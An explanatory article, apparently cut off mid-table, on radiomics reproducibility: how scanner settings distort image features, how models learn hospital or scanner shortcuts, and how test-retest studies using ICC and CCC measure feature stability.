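# What radiomics reproducibility failures reveal about shortcut features in learned models

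## How an imaging model can learn the scanner instead of the disease

Radiomics is the practice of computing many numerical features from a medical image and using them to predict a diagnosis or an outcome. A radiologist might note that a lung tumour is large and has a ragged edge. A radiomics program computes several hundred numbers from the same scan, and researchers then fit a statistical model to find combinations of them that are associated with malignancy, a particular mutation or early death. The word dates from 2012, and Shur, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics in Oncology*, counted more than 1,500 publications containing it in 2020. Part of the appeal is that a scan covers the whole tumour, while a biopsy needle samples one spot.

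The numbers describe an image, and the image depends on the machine as well as the patient. Hospitals differ in their scanners and settings, and in how many of their patients have the disease. A model trained on images from several hospitals can therefore score well by recognizing the hospital. Researchers call this kind of cue a shortcut.

### From scan to prediction

In computed tomography (CT), an X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors record how much of the beam gets through at each angle. Software reconstructs these measurements into a stack of cross-sectional slices. Each slice consists of voxels (pixels with depth), whose brightness reflects how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays. The operator chooses the dose, the slice thickness, and the reconstruction kernel, which is a filter that makes the image sharper or smoother. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet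 and radio pulses, and its brightness values have no fixed unit.

Next a radiologist outlines the tumour, or checks an outline that software has drawn. The program resamples the images to a common voxel size and sorts the brightness values into a limited number of bins, known as grey levels. Shur and colleagues explain that wide bins lose detail and narrow ones preserve noise.

The program then computes the features, which fall into three main families. Shape features, such as volume and sphericity, depend only on the outline. Intensity features, such as the mean, variance and skewness, summarize the brightness values inside the outline, regardless of where each voxel lies. Texture features depend on how those values are arranged. Many studies also pass the image through filters that emphasize edges or fine detail and compute the features again on each filtered copy, which brings the total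 into the hundreds.

The last step is to fit a model, often a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of uninformative features to zero. Shur and colleagues give a rule of thumb of 10 to 15 patients for each feature in the final model. By that rule, a model trained on 100 patients should use at most ten features, chosen from hundreds of candidates.

A texture feature is less mysterious than it sounds. *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (2016), a reference manual that fixes the formulas so that different programs agree, uses this small grid of grey levels as an example:

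```
1  2  2  3
1  2  3  3
4  2  4  1
4  1  2  3
```

One common texture feature is contrast. Its formula is

$$\text{contrast} = \sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, p_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of neighbouring pairs in which one pixel has level $i$ and the other level $j$. In words, contrast is the average squared difference between neighbours. The grid has twelve horizontal pairs. Their squared differences add up to 2 in the top row, 2 in the second, 17 in the third and 11 in the last. The total is 32, and 32 divided by 12 gives a contrast of 2.67. Real software repeats this for the other directions and combines the results.

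Suppose noise raises the second pixel in the top row from 2 to 3. The total becomes 36 and the contrast becomes 3.00, an increase of 12.5 percent, while the grid's mean brightness increases by less than 3 percent.

### How scanner settings alter texture

The same reasoning works for a whole image. Say that each voxel's brightness is the true value of the tissue plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the noise in neighbouring voxels has correlation $r$. Leaving the binning aside, the expected contrast is

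$$\text{contrast of the tissue} + 2\sigma^2(1-r).$$

Contrast therefore rises with the amount of noise and falls as the noise becomes more similar between neighbours. Scanner settings change both the amount of noise and this similarity, and some also change the tissue term.

A lower dose means fewer X-ray photons and a grainier image. *Quality control of CT systems by automated monitoring of key performance indicators* sets out the Brooks formula, in which the noise variance is inversely proportional to the dose and to the slice thickness. Halving either one doubles $\sigma^2$, and with it the noise term. A thick slice also averages everything within its depth, so a small vessel blends into the tissue above and below it, and some real texture disappears along with the noise.

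The kernel acts mainly within the slice. Monnin, Viry and colleagues (2026), in *Task‐based evaluation of axial and multiplanar reconstructions in computed tomography*, measured noise on three CT systems by scanning a cube of water. Soft-tissue kernels let through only coarse noise, averaging about 0.3 cycles per millimetre in thin slices, and high-resolution kernels roughly doubled that frequency. Neighbouring pixels are less correlated in finer noise, so a sharp kernel tends to raise $\sigma^2$ and lower $r$ together.

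*Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics* (Zhao, 2021) shows a lung tumour from a single CT scan, reconstructed at three slice thicknesses, each with a sharp and a smooth kernel. The tumour and the raw measurements are identical in all six versions, but the contrast differs. Real heterogeneity is also easier to see in the sharper images, so a high heterogeneity value could come from the tumour, the kernel or both.

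How much this matters depends on the tissue and the scanner. *Can CT Image Reconstruction Parameters Impact the Predictive Value of Radiomics Features* compared two soft-tissue kernels and found that the choice biased 69 percent of features measured over the whole pancreas and 51 percent of those measured over the tumour. This fits the formula, because noise makes up more of the total where the tissue has little texture of its own. *Robustness of radiomics within photon-counting detector CT*, which studied a newer type of detector, reports that features were fairly robust to changes in dose and kernel but not in slice thickness.

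Deep-learning reconstruction, which uses a neural network to suppress noise, is another source of variation. *Impact of deep learning based reconstruction algorithms on CT radiomic features* compared it with the older standard method on plaques in the carotid artery. The share of the 428 features that were unaffected fell from 75.5 percent at the lowest strength to 40.7 percent at the highest. Intensity features were no more stable than texture features in that study, and each one changed significantly under at least one of the seven algorithms tested. Neha and Shukla (2026), in *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, follow the usual ranking, which treats shape and intensity features as stable and texture features as sensitive. The intensity result fits poorly with that ranking, which is probably best taken as a tendency.

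In MRI, the strength of the magnet has a similar effect. Most clinical machines run at 1.5 or 3 tesla. *Impact of Preprocessing and Harmonization Methods on the Removal of Scanner Effects* explains that the stronger field gives more signal relative to noise and allows finer resolution. It also changes the relaxation times, or how long tissue takes to return to rest after a radio pulse. These times largely determine how bright one tissue looks beside another. The stronger field also worsens distortions caused by differences in magnetic susceptibility, for example near air.

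The evidence on the size of the effect is also mixed. *Influence of Magnetic Field Strength on Magnetic Resonance Imaging Radiomics Features* concludes that tumour texture features measured at 1.5 and 3 tesla are not interchangeable. *Quantitative variations in texture analysis features dependent on MRI scanning parameters* used a phantom, a manufactured object scanned in place of a patient, and found an average contrast of 16.9 at 1.5 tesla and 18.9 at 3 tesla, a difference that chance could explain. A few other features differed clearly.

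### Fixed formulas and learned embeddings

Contrast has an explicit formula, so we can work out on paper how it responds to noise. A deep neural network has no such formula, because it learns in training how to turn an image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The only practical way to find out how a kernel affects those numbers is to feed in images and measure.

A second difference is when the labels come in. A radiomic formula stays the same whatever the task, but a network trained to predict a diagnosis adjusts its features toward anything that helps the prediction, including traces of the scanner. Instead of training a whole network, many medical projects now freeze a foundation model (one trained on a large, broad dataset and reused for many tasks) and fit a small classifier to its embeddings. The embeddings are then as fixed as radiomic features, but the classifier can still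 give weight to whichever of them carry information about the site, meaning the scanner or hospital an image came from.

An embedding can also contain information about the site that the classifier does not use. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls the presence of such information cue encoding and its use cue reliance, and the distinction will matter for almost every test of a learned model.

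### What makes a cue a shortcut

The standard account of shortcut learning is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions, such as those in real use. Its toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three also work on new images with the same arrangement, so test scores on those images can't show which rule the network uses. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

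A model that relies on a shortcut still works on new examples from the same source as its training data, unlike an ordinary overfitted model, which has memorized quirks of its training examples. Shortcuts can also come from something other than the scanner. One published radiomics signature, for example, turned out to track tumour volume.

A cue can become a shortcut only if it is visible in the input and correlates with the label. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, state both conditions and apply them to foundation models as well. They explain that rewarding only accuracy in training does not discourage a classifier from using such a cue. For example, recognizing the hospital can help a model only if hospitals have different shares of diseased patients and the images carry some trace of their origin.

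A cue can be visible to a model even when people cannot see it. Anyone can see a metal marker on an X-ray film, but *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites earlier work by the same group in which Alzheimer's classifiers used information about the patient's sex and race in brain MRI scans, though a person could not make out any cue to either. If a radiologist sees no difference between images from two scanners, that is therefore weak evidence that a network cannot use one.

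The two conditions make a shortcut possible, but they don't determine whether a model will take it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with artificial data containing two cues. The better cue gave the right label 90 percent of the time, while the other was less reliable but easier to extract, for instance because it had a much larger scale in the input. Networks with even one nonlinear layer relied on the easy cue more than an optimal classifier would, and when it was sufficiently easier to extract, they relied on it over the better one. Linear models showed little of this bias. In images, making an object bigger was enough to make it the easier cue. Scanner noise covers the entire image, which suggests that it would also be an easy cue, though the study tested coloured circles and squares, not scans.

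### Two meanings of "non-robust"

Radiomics papers often call a feature non-robust when its value shifts with the scanner, the settings or the outline, and the term has that meaning here. It means something else in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give the formal version. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some positive $\rho$. It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an adversary may make:

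$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is non-robust in their sense.

To show that such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images imperceptibly, so that a standard network took a dog, say, for a cat, and then labelled the image "cat". To a person the whole dataset looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified ordinary, unaltered test images well. (Not every adversarial example works through such features, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out and Ilyas and colleagues themselves allow.)

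Non-robust features in the adversarial sense predict the label by definition, including on new data from the same source. A radiomic feature, however, can change with every reconstruction kernel and have no predictive value. Adversarial changes to an image are also chosen to do the most damage to the model's predictions, while the changes caused by a new scanner are not. Evidence that a model resists adversarial attack therefore does not show that it will stay accurate on images from a new scanner.

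### A good score without any knowledge of the disease

Most results in this field are reported as an AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Take two hospitals with 100 patients each. At hospital A 60 of them have the disease, and at hospital B 10 do. A model detects nothing except which hospital an image came from, and gives every patient at A a high score and every patient at B a low one. To find its AUC, pair each of the 70 diseased patients with each of the 130 healthy ones:

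| Diseased patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Order | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 60 × 90 = 5,400 | right | 5,400 |
| A | A | 60 × 40 = 2,400 | tie | 1,200 |
| B | B | 10 × 90 = 900 | tie | 450 |
| B | A | 10 × 40 = 400 | wrong | 0 |
| All | All | 9,100 | | 7,050 |

The pooled AUC is 7,050 divided by 9,100, or about 0.77, which is higher than many radiomics papers report. But within either hospital every pair is a tie and the AUC is exactly 0.5, so the model cannot help a doctor at A or B decide which patient to treat. Testing on new patients from the same two hospitals would not reveal this, because the imbalance would be the same. If the proportions swapped, with 10 diseased patients at A and 60 at B, the same model's AUC would be 0.23.

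Kina and Petersen produced this kind of performance collapse with real images. They trained a standard network to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, using a dataset in which 75 percent of the patients with the disease had a drain inserted to treat it and most of the other patients did not. The network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together, and 0.226 where they did not. The test set had only 100 images, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by its small size. Rescaling the scores separately for patients with and without a drain brought both AUCs to 0.73 without retraining. The network had evidently learned signs of the disease too, but the drain had a much stronger effect on its scores. This correction requires knowing which patients have a drain.

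The hospital can be a legitimate cue. A patient at A is more likely to be ill, and site can correlate with severity or with how doctors refer patients. The problem arises when people think a model's score reflects the tumour, but the score depends on an imbalance that may not exist at the next hospital.

Survival studies use the C-index, which applies the same idea to time. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, with 0.5 again for guessing. A pair is comparable if we know who died first. For example, a patient who died at ten months and one still alive at fourteen are comparable, but they would not be if the second had left the study at six months. A model can inflate its C-index by recognizing the hospital in the same way. If patients at hospital A tend to die sooner than those at B, ranking every patient at A as higher risk gets most pairs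 with one patient from each hospital right.

Several checks can catch a model like this, each in a different way. Repeat scans and phantoms identify features that vary with the measurement, whether or not any model uses them. A negative control destroys the supposed signal and reruns the analysis to see whether the model performs just as well without it. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict the site from the features or embeddings, tests whether the cue is detectable in them at all. Testing on a hospital left out of training measures how much performance drops when the cue stops working, as it did for chest X-ray models that had learned to recognize the hospital. Harmonization tries to remove the site differences, and the other tests need to be repeated afterward. Editing only the suspected cue in an image comes closest to showing that the model's output depends on it.

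## Measuring whether a feature survives a repeat scan

The most basic check on a feature is a test-retest study, which needs neither a model nor a diagnosis. A researcher scans the same person or object twice, computes the features from both images and compares the values. A tumour hardly changes in fifteen minutes, so if the scans are that close together, any sizeable difference in the values comes from the measurement.

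*Repeatability and reproducibility study of radiomic features* (Jha, Mithun and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes repeatability, which is agreement between measurements under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement when the scanner, settings, software or operator changes. A feature can be repeatable without being reproducible, and treating evidence of repeatability as evidence of reproducibility causes a good deal of confusion.

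### Four ways to repeat a measurement

The common designs, roughly from the mildest to the most severe, are these:

| Design | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Same patient, same scanner, two scans | Patient, scanner, settings | Position, breathing, noise |
| One scan, several reconstructions | Patient, position, raw measurements | Kernel, slice thickness or other processing |
| One phantom, several scanners | The object | Scanner, position, often settings |
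| Same patient, several scanners | Patient | Scanner, position, breathing, often settings |

Reconstructing one scan in several ways isolates the effect of the software, because the tumour's position and the recorded X-rays are the same in every version. Scanning a phantom on different machines also captures differences between scanners. Few patients would agree to eight CT scans for a reproducibility study, since each one adds radiation, but a phantom can be sent from hospital to hospital. However, its plastic and foam don't have the texture of a tumour. Scanning the same patients on several machines avoids that problem and comes closest to what happens when hospitals pool their data. This is easier to justify with MRI, which uses no X-rays.

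The outline is another source of variation in all four designs. Some researchers copy one outline to every image, which removes its effect, and others redraw it each time, which is closer to clinical practice.

### The intraclass correlation coefficient

Most of these studies score a feature by its intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of its total variance that comes from real differences between subjects:

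$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between subjects}}{\text{variance between subjects} + \text{variance within subjects}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that repeated measurements of a patient always agree. An ICC near 0 means that two measurements of one patient differ about as much as measurements of two different patients.

What counts as a difference between subjects depends on the design. Take a texture feature whose value is the sum of a patient's own level, an offset that the scanner adds to everyone, and random noise. Say that the variance is 4 for patients, 5 for scanners and 1 for noise. Three studies of this one feature would give three different answers:

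| Study | Variance between patients | Variance within a patient | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient scanned twice on one scanner | 4 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| The same patients moved between scanners | 4 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| Patients from many hospitals, each rescanned on their own scanner | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.9 |

With a single scanner, the offset is the same for every patient and drops out. When patients move between scanners, the difference in offsets makes their repeat measurements disagree. In the pooled cohort, both of a patient's scans carry the local scanner's offset, which differs between hospitals. The calculation counts this offset as a property of the patient because nothing in the data distinguishes the two.

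The feature therefore scores best in the study where more than half of the apparent difference between patients comes from differences between scanners. A scanner's effect on a feature can be highly repeatable, so anyone who runs a test-retest study across several hospitals and keeps the features with the highest ICC may be selecting for scanner effects, which the model should not use.

The version of the ICC matters too. Jha and colleagues give the formula

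$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)\,MS_E}$$

where $MS_R$ is the mean square between subjects, $MS_E$ is the mean square of the residual error and $k$ is the number of measurements per subject. This is the consistency form, which ignores any offset that shifts all subjects equally. If the patients in the example all went through the same two scanners, the expected values would be $MS_R = 2 \times 4 + 1 = 9$ and $MS_E = 1$, and the ICC would be 8/10, or 0.8, despite the change of scanner. The absolute-agreement form counts the offset as error and gives the 0.4 in the table. A model with a fixed threshold needs absolute agreement, because an offset can push every patient at a hospital over the line.

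### The concordance correlation coefficient

The main alternative is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which compares two sets of measurements. Lu, Ehmke and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Agreement between Radiomic Features Computed for Multiple CT Imaging Settings*, give it as

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

where $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the two means, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ the standard deviations, and $\rho$ the ordinary correlation. If one scanner doubled every value, the ordinary correlation would still be perfect. The CCC would fall, because it measures how close the points lie to the line on which both values are equal.

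In the example, the variance on each scanner is 4 + 1 = 5 and the covariance between scanners is 4. The squared difference between two scanners' means averages 10, twice the between-scanner variance. For a pair with this squared difference, the CCC is (2 × 4) / (5 + 5 + 10) = 0.4, the same as the absolute-agreement ICC.

### Cut-offs, and what they depend on

Researchers usually report how many features exceed a cut-off, but they don't agree on where to set it. Jha and colleagues call an ICC of at least 0.90 good and anything up to 0.75 poor. On another common scale, 0.75 is already excellent. *Enhancing the Clinical Utility of Radiomics* lists MRI studies with cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9. Vahidi Noghani, Rotkopf and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Impact of Different Energy Levels of Virtual Monoenergetic Reconstructions on Radiomic Features* that there is no universal standard. Without the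 cut-off, a result such as "half of the features were stable" means little.

Both coefficients also depend on how much the subjects differ. If the patients in the example had a variance of 36 instead of 4, the ICC between scanners would be 36/42, or 0.86, with the same scanners and noise. An ICC therefore describes a feature in a particular group of subjects and tissue. *Impact of dose reduction and multi-parametric harmonization on multi-organ radiomics robustness* gives an example from positron emission tomography (PET), which maps a radioactive tracer in the body. Across dose levels and processing conditions, 35 of 107 features reached an ICC of 0.75 in at least one part of the body. Many features were stable in the bladder, but only a few were stable in the kidneys or aorta.

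### Two lung scans within fifteen minutes

The best-known test-retest data in radiomics come from 32 people with lung cancer who each had two CT scans within 15 minutes. One series of images from the study is public under the name RIDER (Reference Image Database to Evaluate Therapy Response), and researchers have used it to check whether their features are repeatable.

In *Reproducibility of radiomics for deciphering tumor phenotype with imaging*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2016) used the full data, which included six reconstructions of every scan, at three slice thicknesses with a sharp and a smooth kernel for each. Three radiologists outlined each tumour on all twelve image series, waiting two to three weeks between sessions to avoid remembering their earlier outlines. The researchers kept the volume on which at least two radiologists agreed and computed 89 features from it.

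When both scans had the same thickness and kernel, 74 to 93 percent of the features reached a CCC of 0.85, depending on the setting. When the thickness was the same but one scan had the sharp kernel and the other the smooth one, only 18 or 19 percent did. These were mainly measures of size, some measures of shape, the mean brightness, and textures computed after heavy smoothing. Almost all other texture features fell below 0.85.

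The public RIDER images are the thin, sharp series, so a group that screens its features on RIDER alone is using the setting where the most features passed, out of the six tested, at least at this cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.90, the share of features that pass in that series drops from 93 to 75 percent, and at 0.95 it drops to 39 percent.

In a small study, one patient can change these scores a lot. Zhao and colleagues had a patient whose tumour was about a centimetre across and lay next to blood vessels. One radiologist left the vessels out on the first scan and included part of them on the second. Dropping this patient raised the CCC of one texture feature from 0.28 to 0.76, while the CCC of the mean brightness stayed at 0.98. Zhao and colleagues reported their results for the other 31 patients.

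Their comparison of kernels also includes the effect of a second scan. Lu and colleagues removed that effect by comparing six reconstructions of each patient's first scan with one another. They merged similar features into 23 groups and averaged the CCC over the groups. The average was above 0.8 for three of the fifteen pairs of settings, and each of those three pairs shared a kernel and differed by one step in slice thickness. The average was lowest, at about 0.5, between sharp images with thinner slices and smooth images with the thickest slices.

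Changing the kernel and the slice thickness together sometimes affected the features less than changing the kernel alone. Features from thin slices with a smooth kernel agreed fairly well with features from thick slices with a sharp kernel. Lu and colleagues explain that thick slices and smooth kernels both blur the image, so the two changes partly cancel out. Two hospitals with quite different protocols can therefore get similar feature values, so comparing their settings is a poor substitute for measuring the features.

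Larger changes in slice thickness can make most features of small lesions hard to reproduce. *Deep learning–based CT slice synthesis improves radiomic feature reproducibility and discriminative performance* compares features from lung nodule images with 1 mm and 5 mm slices. The typical CCC was 0.13, and only 10 of 1,080 features reached 0.85. This is probably largely because a small nodule may appear in only two or three of the 5 mm slices.

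### What phantoms add

Jha and colleagues combined several of these designs. They scanned a standard phantom on three CT scanners, two from Philips and one from GE, with six protocols that varied the tube current and the slice thickness. They ran each protocol twice, 30 minutes apart, without moving the phantom, and computed 1,080 features from one fluid-filled sphere. They also analysed the RIDER images, as well as scans of 104 lung cancer patients who had each undergone three clinical protocols on a single scanner. The share of features with an ICC of at least 0.9 was:

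| Comparison | Features passing |
|---|---|
| RIDER patients, repeat scan | 82% |
| Phantom, repeat scan, all scanners together | 45% |
| Phantom, different protocols on one scanner | 30% |
| Phantom, different scanners | 14% |
| Patients, three protocols on one scanner | 19% |

The drop from 45 to 14 percent in the phantom is what one would expect from changing the scanner, and it may be an underestimate because the consistency form of the ICC ignores a constant offset. More surprisingly, the phantom did worse than the patients on a plain repeat scan. This is probably because tumours differ a great deal from one another while a uniform sphere has almost no variation, so the same noise makes up a larger share of the total variance in the phantom. Phantoms can also do better than people. *Test–Retest Data for the Assessment of Breast MRI Radiomic Feature Repeatability* cites an MRI study with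 an average ICC of 0.96 in a phantom and 0.86 in the brains of healthy volunteers, and warns that phantom results tend to be too optimistic.

Across all experiments, 138 of the 1,080 features (13 percent) had a median ICC above 0.9. Tumour volume was the most stable, at 0.99, and 30 of the 138 features tracked it so closely that Jha and colleagues removed them. Some texture features may be stable simply because they measure size.

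Even a single scanner can produce most of this instability. In *Influence of scan mode, tilt, and radiation dose on CT radiomic metrics*, Yadav, Lei and colleagues (2026) put six 3D-printed texture inserts into a model of the abdomen and scanned it twice at each of twelve combinations of two scan modes, two tilts and three doses. They simulated the tilt in software and kept slice thickness, kernel and voltage constant. Of 93 features, 34 percent had an ICC of at least 0.6 on a repeat scan at every setting, and only 13 percent were robust when the settings changed. (The conclusion gives the number of robust features as 13, but the results list 12, which is 13 percent of 93.) The cut-off of 0.6 is lenient, since an ICC of 0.6 is poor on the scale that Jha and colleagues used.

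Pooling features can hide the problem altogether. In *Evaluating consistency of radiomic features derived from CT images*, Tu, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a phantom from lung-like foam and a vial of water for about 25 Canadian dollars. They scanned it on eight GE machines at six cancer centres in British Columbia, using each centre's routine protocol. The ICC was above 0.94 and they found no statistically significant differences between centres, which seems to support combining the data.

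But there was only one phantom, so the "subjects" in that ICC were the features themselves, and their typical values ranged from about 0.1 to about a million. With differences that large in the denominator, almost any disagreement between scanners looks small. Tu and colleagues also computed each feature's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation across scanners divided by its mean. On average, only 52.5 percent of features varied by 10 percent or less, and a third varied by more than 20 percent. They conclude that the centres need to leave out or standardize some features before pooling their images.

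Newer scanners still have this problem. A photon-counting CT scanner records the energy of each X-ray photon, and its software can produce an image as if all the X-rays had the same energy. Vahidi Noghani and colleagues produced images at 16 such energies from existing scans of apples, onions, limes and kiwis, and copied the same outline to every version. About 93 percent of 91 features reached an agreement score of 0.9 on a repeat scan at the same energy. Only 25 percent did between the lowest and highest energies, even though both images came from one scan. The figure was also about 25 percent when the images at those two energies came from separate scans, so the second scan added almost no further disagreement.

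Wolf, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Photon-counting detector CT-based virtual monoenergetic reconstructions*, found a similar contrast with fruit and onions, but a different pattern when they applied the same reconstructions to the heart muscle of 23 patients. There, most features were stable between high energies, but fewer than one in ten were stable between the lowest energy and any other. The patients, unlike the fruit, had received an iodine contrast agent, whose brightness changes steeply at low energies. A feature that is stable in a phantom therefore also needs testing in the tissue where doctors would use it.

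### The same patients on different scanners

Wennmann, Bauer and colleagues (2022) used the most demanding design in *In Vivo Repeatability and Multiscanner Reproducibility of MRI Radiomics Features in Patients*. They recruited 55 people with monoclonal plasma cell disorders, which affect the bone marrow. Each had a reference MRI scan at 1.5 tesla, followed by four kinds of retest: after getting up and lying down again, with a second protocol, on another 1.5 tesla scanner, and on a 3 tesla scanner. The researchers rescaled the brightness of each image to that of muscle, then computed features from the marrow of the left hip bone.

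The number of features with an ICC of at least 0.8 was:

| Retest | Intensity (of 89) | Texture (of 169) | Together (of 258) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositioning only | 54 | 21 | 75 |
| Second protocol | 58 | 13 | 71 |
| Another 1.5 tesla scanner | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| 3 tesla scanner | 49 | 7 | 56 |
| All of the above | 25 | 6 | 31 |

These counts exclude the 37 shape features, 35 of which passed the simple retest. Of the 75 other features that passed it, 44 failed at least one of the harder tests. Only 6 of 169 texture features passed every test. Reproducibility was worse on the second 1.5 tesla scanner than on the 3 tesla one, so using the same magnet strength does not guarantee matching features.

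All the scanners came from one manufacturer, and a mix of manufacturers would probably have left fewer than 31 features. Wennmann and colleagues conclude that features chosen only for repeatability are not necessarily suitable for models meant for use in several hospitals, but it doesn't follow that a model built on the 31 would work better across hospitals.

Mitchell-Hay, Ahearn and colleagues (2022) reported an even worse result in *Investigation of the Inter- and Intrascanner Reproducibility and Repeatability of Radiomics Features*. Fourteen people visited each of three institutions twice, and all three used 1.5 tesla scanners from the same manufacturer. According to *Enhancing the Clinical Utility of Radiomics*, only 8 of 1,596 features were repeatable at every centre, with a cut-off of 0.9. The researchers computed the features over the whole brain, which may differ less between people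 than tumours do, and this could explain part of the low repeatability.

### What the standardisation initiative fixed

Some of the early disagreement between radiomics studies came from software rather than scanners, because two programs could compute the same named feature differently. The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI) addressed this with its reference manual, the source of the grid of grey levels in the previous section. It also provides test images with reference values so that developers can check their software.

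The manual solves a real problem, but it applies only after the image exists. Two programs that follow it will compute the same contrast for the clean grid, and the same inflated value once a pixel is noisy. The formula does not include the dose, the kernel, the slice thickness or the strength of the magnet.

Researchers following the manual still have to choose some of the computation settings. Jha and colleagues resampled their images to 2 mm voxels, and Lu and colleagues to 0.5 mm. Both choices are legitimate, but they can give different values for the same tumour. *Robust radiomics*, a review of guidelines, reports that the initiative advises using the same preprocessing settings for all centres in a study. Tu and colleagues add that complying with the standard does not guarantee reproducible features.

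### The same test on learned features

A test-retest study can also assess features that have no formula. In *Evaluating the robustness of features generated by a foundation model*, Park, Yadav and colleagues applied the design with several reconstructions to a network pretrained on cancer images. They took 59 low-dose CT scans from lung cancer screening, each with at least one nodule, and reconstructed every scan with three kernels and two slice thicknesses. The network turned a 50 mm cube around each nodule into 4,096 numbers. For comparison, they computed 92 ordinary intensity and texture features with Pyradiomics, a standard program. They used a medium kernel with 1 mm slices as the reference for the other five conditions.

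| | Foundation model | Pyradiomics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCC, worst to best condition | 0.937 to 0.984 | 0.674 to 0.843 |
| Features with a CCC of at least 0.9 | 85.7% to 100% | 38.5% to 59.3% |

The learned features were clearly more stable, but some of the gap may come from the input. A 50 mm cube around a small nodule is mostly lung, vessels and chest wall, and this large-scale anatomy looks much the same under any kernel. The embedding could be stable because of the surroundings rather than the nodule. The published abstract of *Evaluating the robustness of features generated by a foundation model from CT* (Aberle, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the model's features separated cancers from other nodules well, but that performance varied with the reconstruction. Only 7 of the 56 labelled nodules were cancers, so neither finding is very firm.

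Stability can also be a sign that an embedding distinguishes very little. *REFORM-3D* (Assefa, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) resampled the same scans to different voxel spacings and measured how far the embeddings of several frozen networks moved. On a set of abdominal CT scans, the embeddings of a network called VoCo moved about one twenty-third as far as those of Med3DINO-SA, the paper's own network. Yet a classifier trained at one spacing and applied at another scored 81.0 with Med3DINO-SA and 74.6 with VoCo. In an illustrative comparison, VoCo gave the same organ at two spacings a similarity of 0.99, but gave different organs an average similarity of about 0.86. Unlike a raw distance between embeddings, the ICC and the CCC offer some protection against this problem, because they compare the change with the spread between subjects.

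A kernel can leave a trace in the embedding as a whole even when each feature has a high CCC. Suppose that a new kernel shifts a feature by $d$ standard deviations in every patient and changes nothing else. The CCC is then $2/(2+d^2)$, so a CCC of 0.95 allows a shift of about a third of a standard deviation. If the values follow a bell curve, that one feature identifies the kernel with an AUC of only 0.59, but the sum of a hundred independent features with the same shift would have an AUC of about 0.99. The features of a real embedding are not independent, but this one has 4,096 of them.

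Real kernels seem to produce consistent shifts of this kind. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) examines the internal features of a nodule detector on scans from four manufacturers. Changing from a soft to a sharp kernel moved the features in nearly the same direction for all four, with cosine similarities between 0.91 and 0.96, where 1 means identical directions. The researchers had expected each manufacturer's kernels to behave differently. If the shift had been a constant offset, ComBat, a statistical method for aligning features across sites, could in principle subtract it, but a classifier could learn to use it just as easily.

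## Choosing features by repeatability, and what that gains

Most researchers use repeat measurements to discard every feature whose ICC or CCC falls below a cut-off, then train the model on the rest. A heading in one review, *Crohn’s disease*, advises researchers to "prioritize reproducibility before predictivity".

Discarding features with poor repeatability helps in several ways. Measurement error weakens a feature's correlation with the outcome. If the error is random, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the ICC, so a feature with an ICC of 0.5 keeps about 71 percent of it. An unstable feature may also shift at a new hospital and change the model's predictions. And with hundreds of features and perhaps a hundred patients, some features will correlate with the outcome by chance. Discarding features leaves fewer of these, and because the filter doesn't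 use the outcome, it can't favour them.

Researchers often measure repeatability without scanning the patient again. In *An Interpretable Multimodal Model Integrating Multiparametric MRI Radiomics and Body Composition*, a study of growths in the rectum, a radiologist outlined 30 cases again after a month, and the researchers kept the features with an ICC of at least 0.80. This tests only whether a feature stays stable when the outline is redrawn, so a feature could score perfectly and still change from one scanner to the next.

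### A test at seven other hospitals

Wennmann and colleagues, whose rescans of 55 patients had left 31 stable features, put the advice to a direct test in 2025. They trained models to estimate from an MRI scan how far plasma cells had infiltrated a patient's bone marrow. They had 117 scans for training, 42 for an internal test and 143 from seven other centres for an external test. They tried three kinds of model, with all the features and then with only the reproducible ones. For two of them, the correlation between predicted and actual infiltration at the other centres was:

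| Model | All features | Reproducible features only |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector model | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Random forest | 0.44 | 0.33 |

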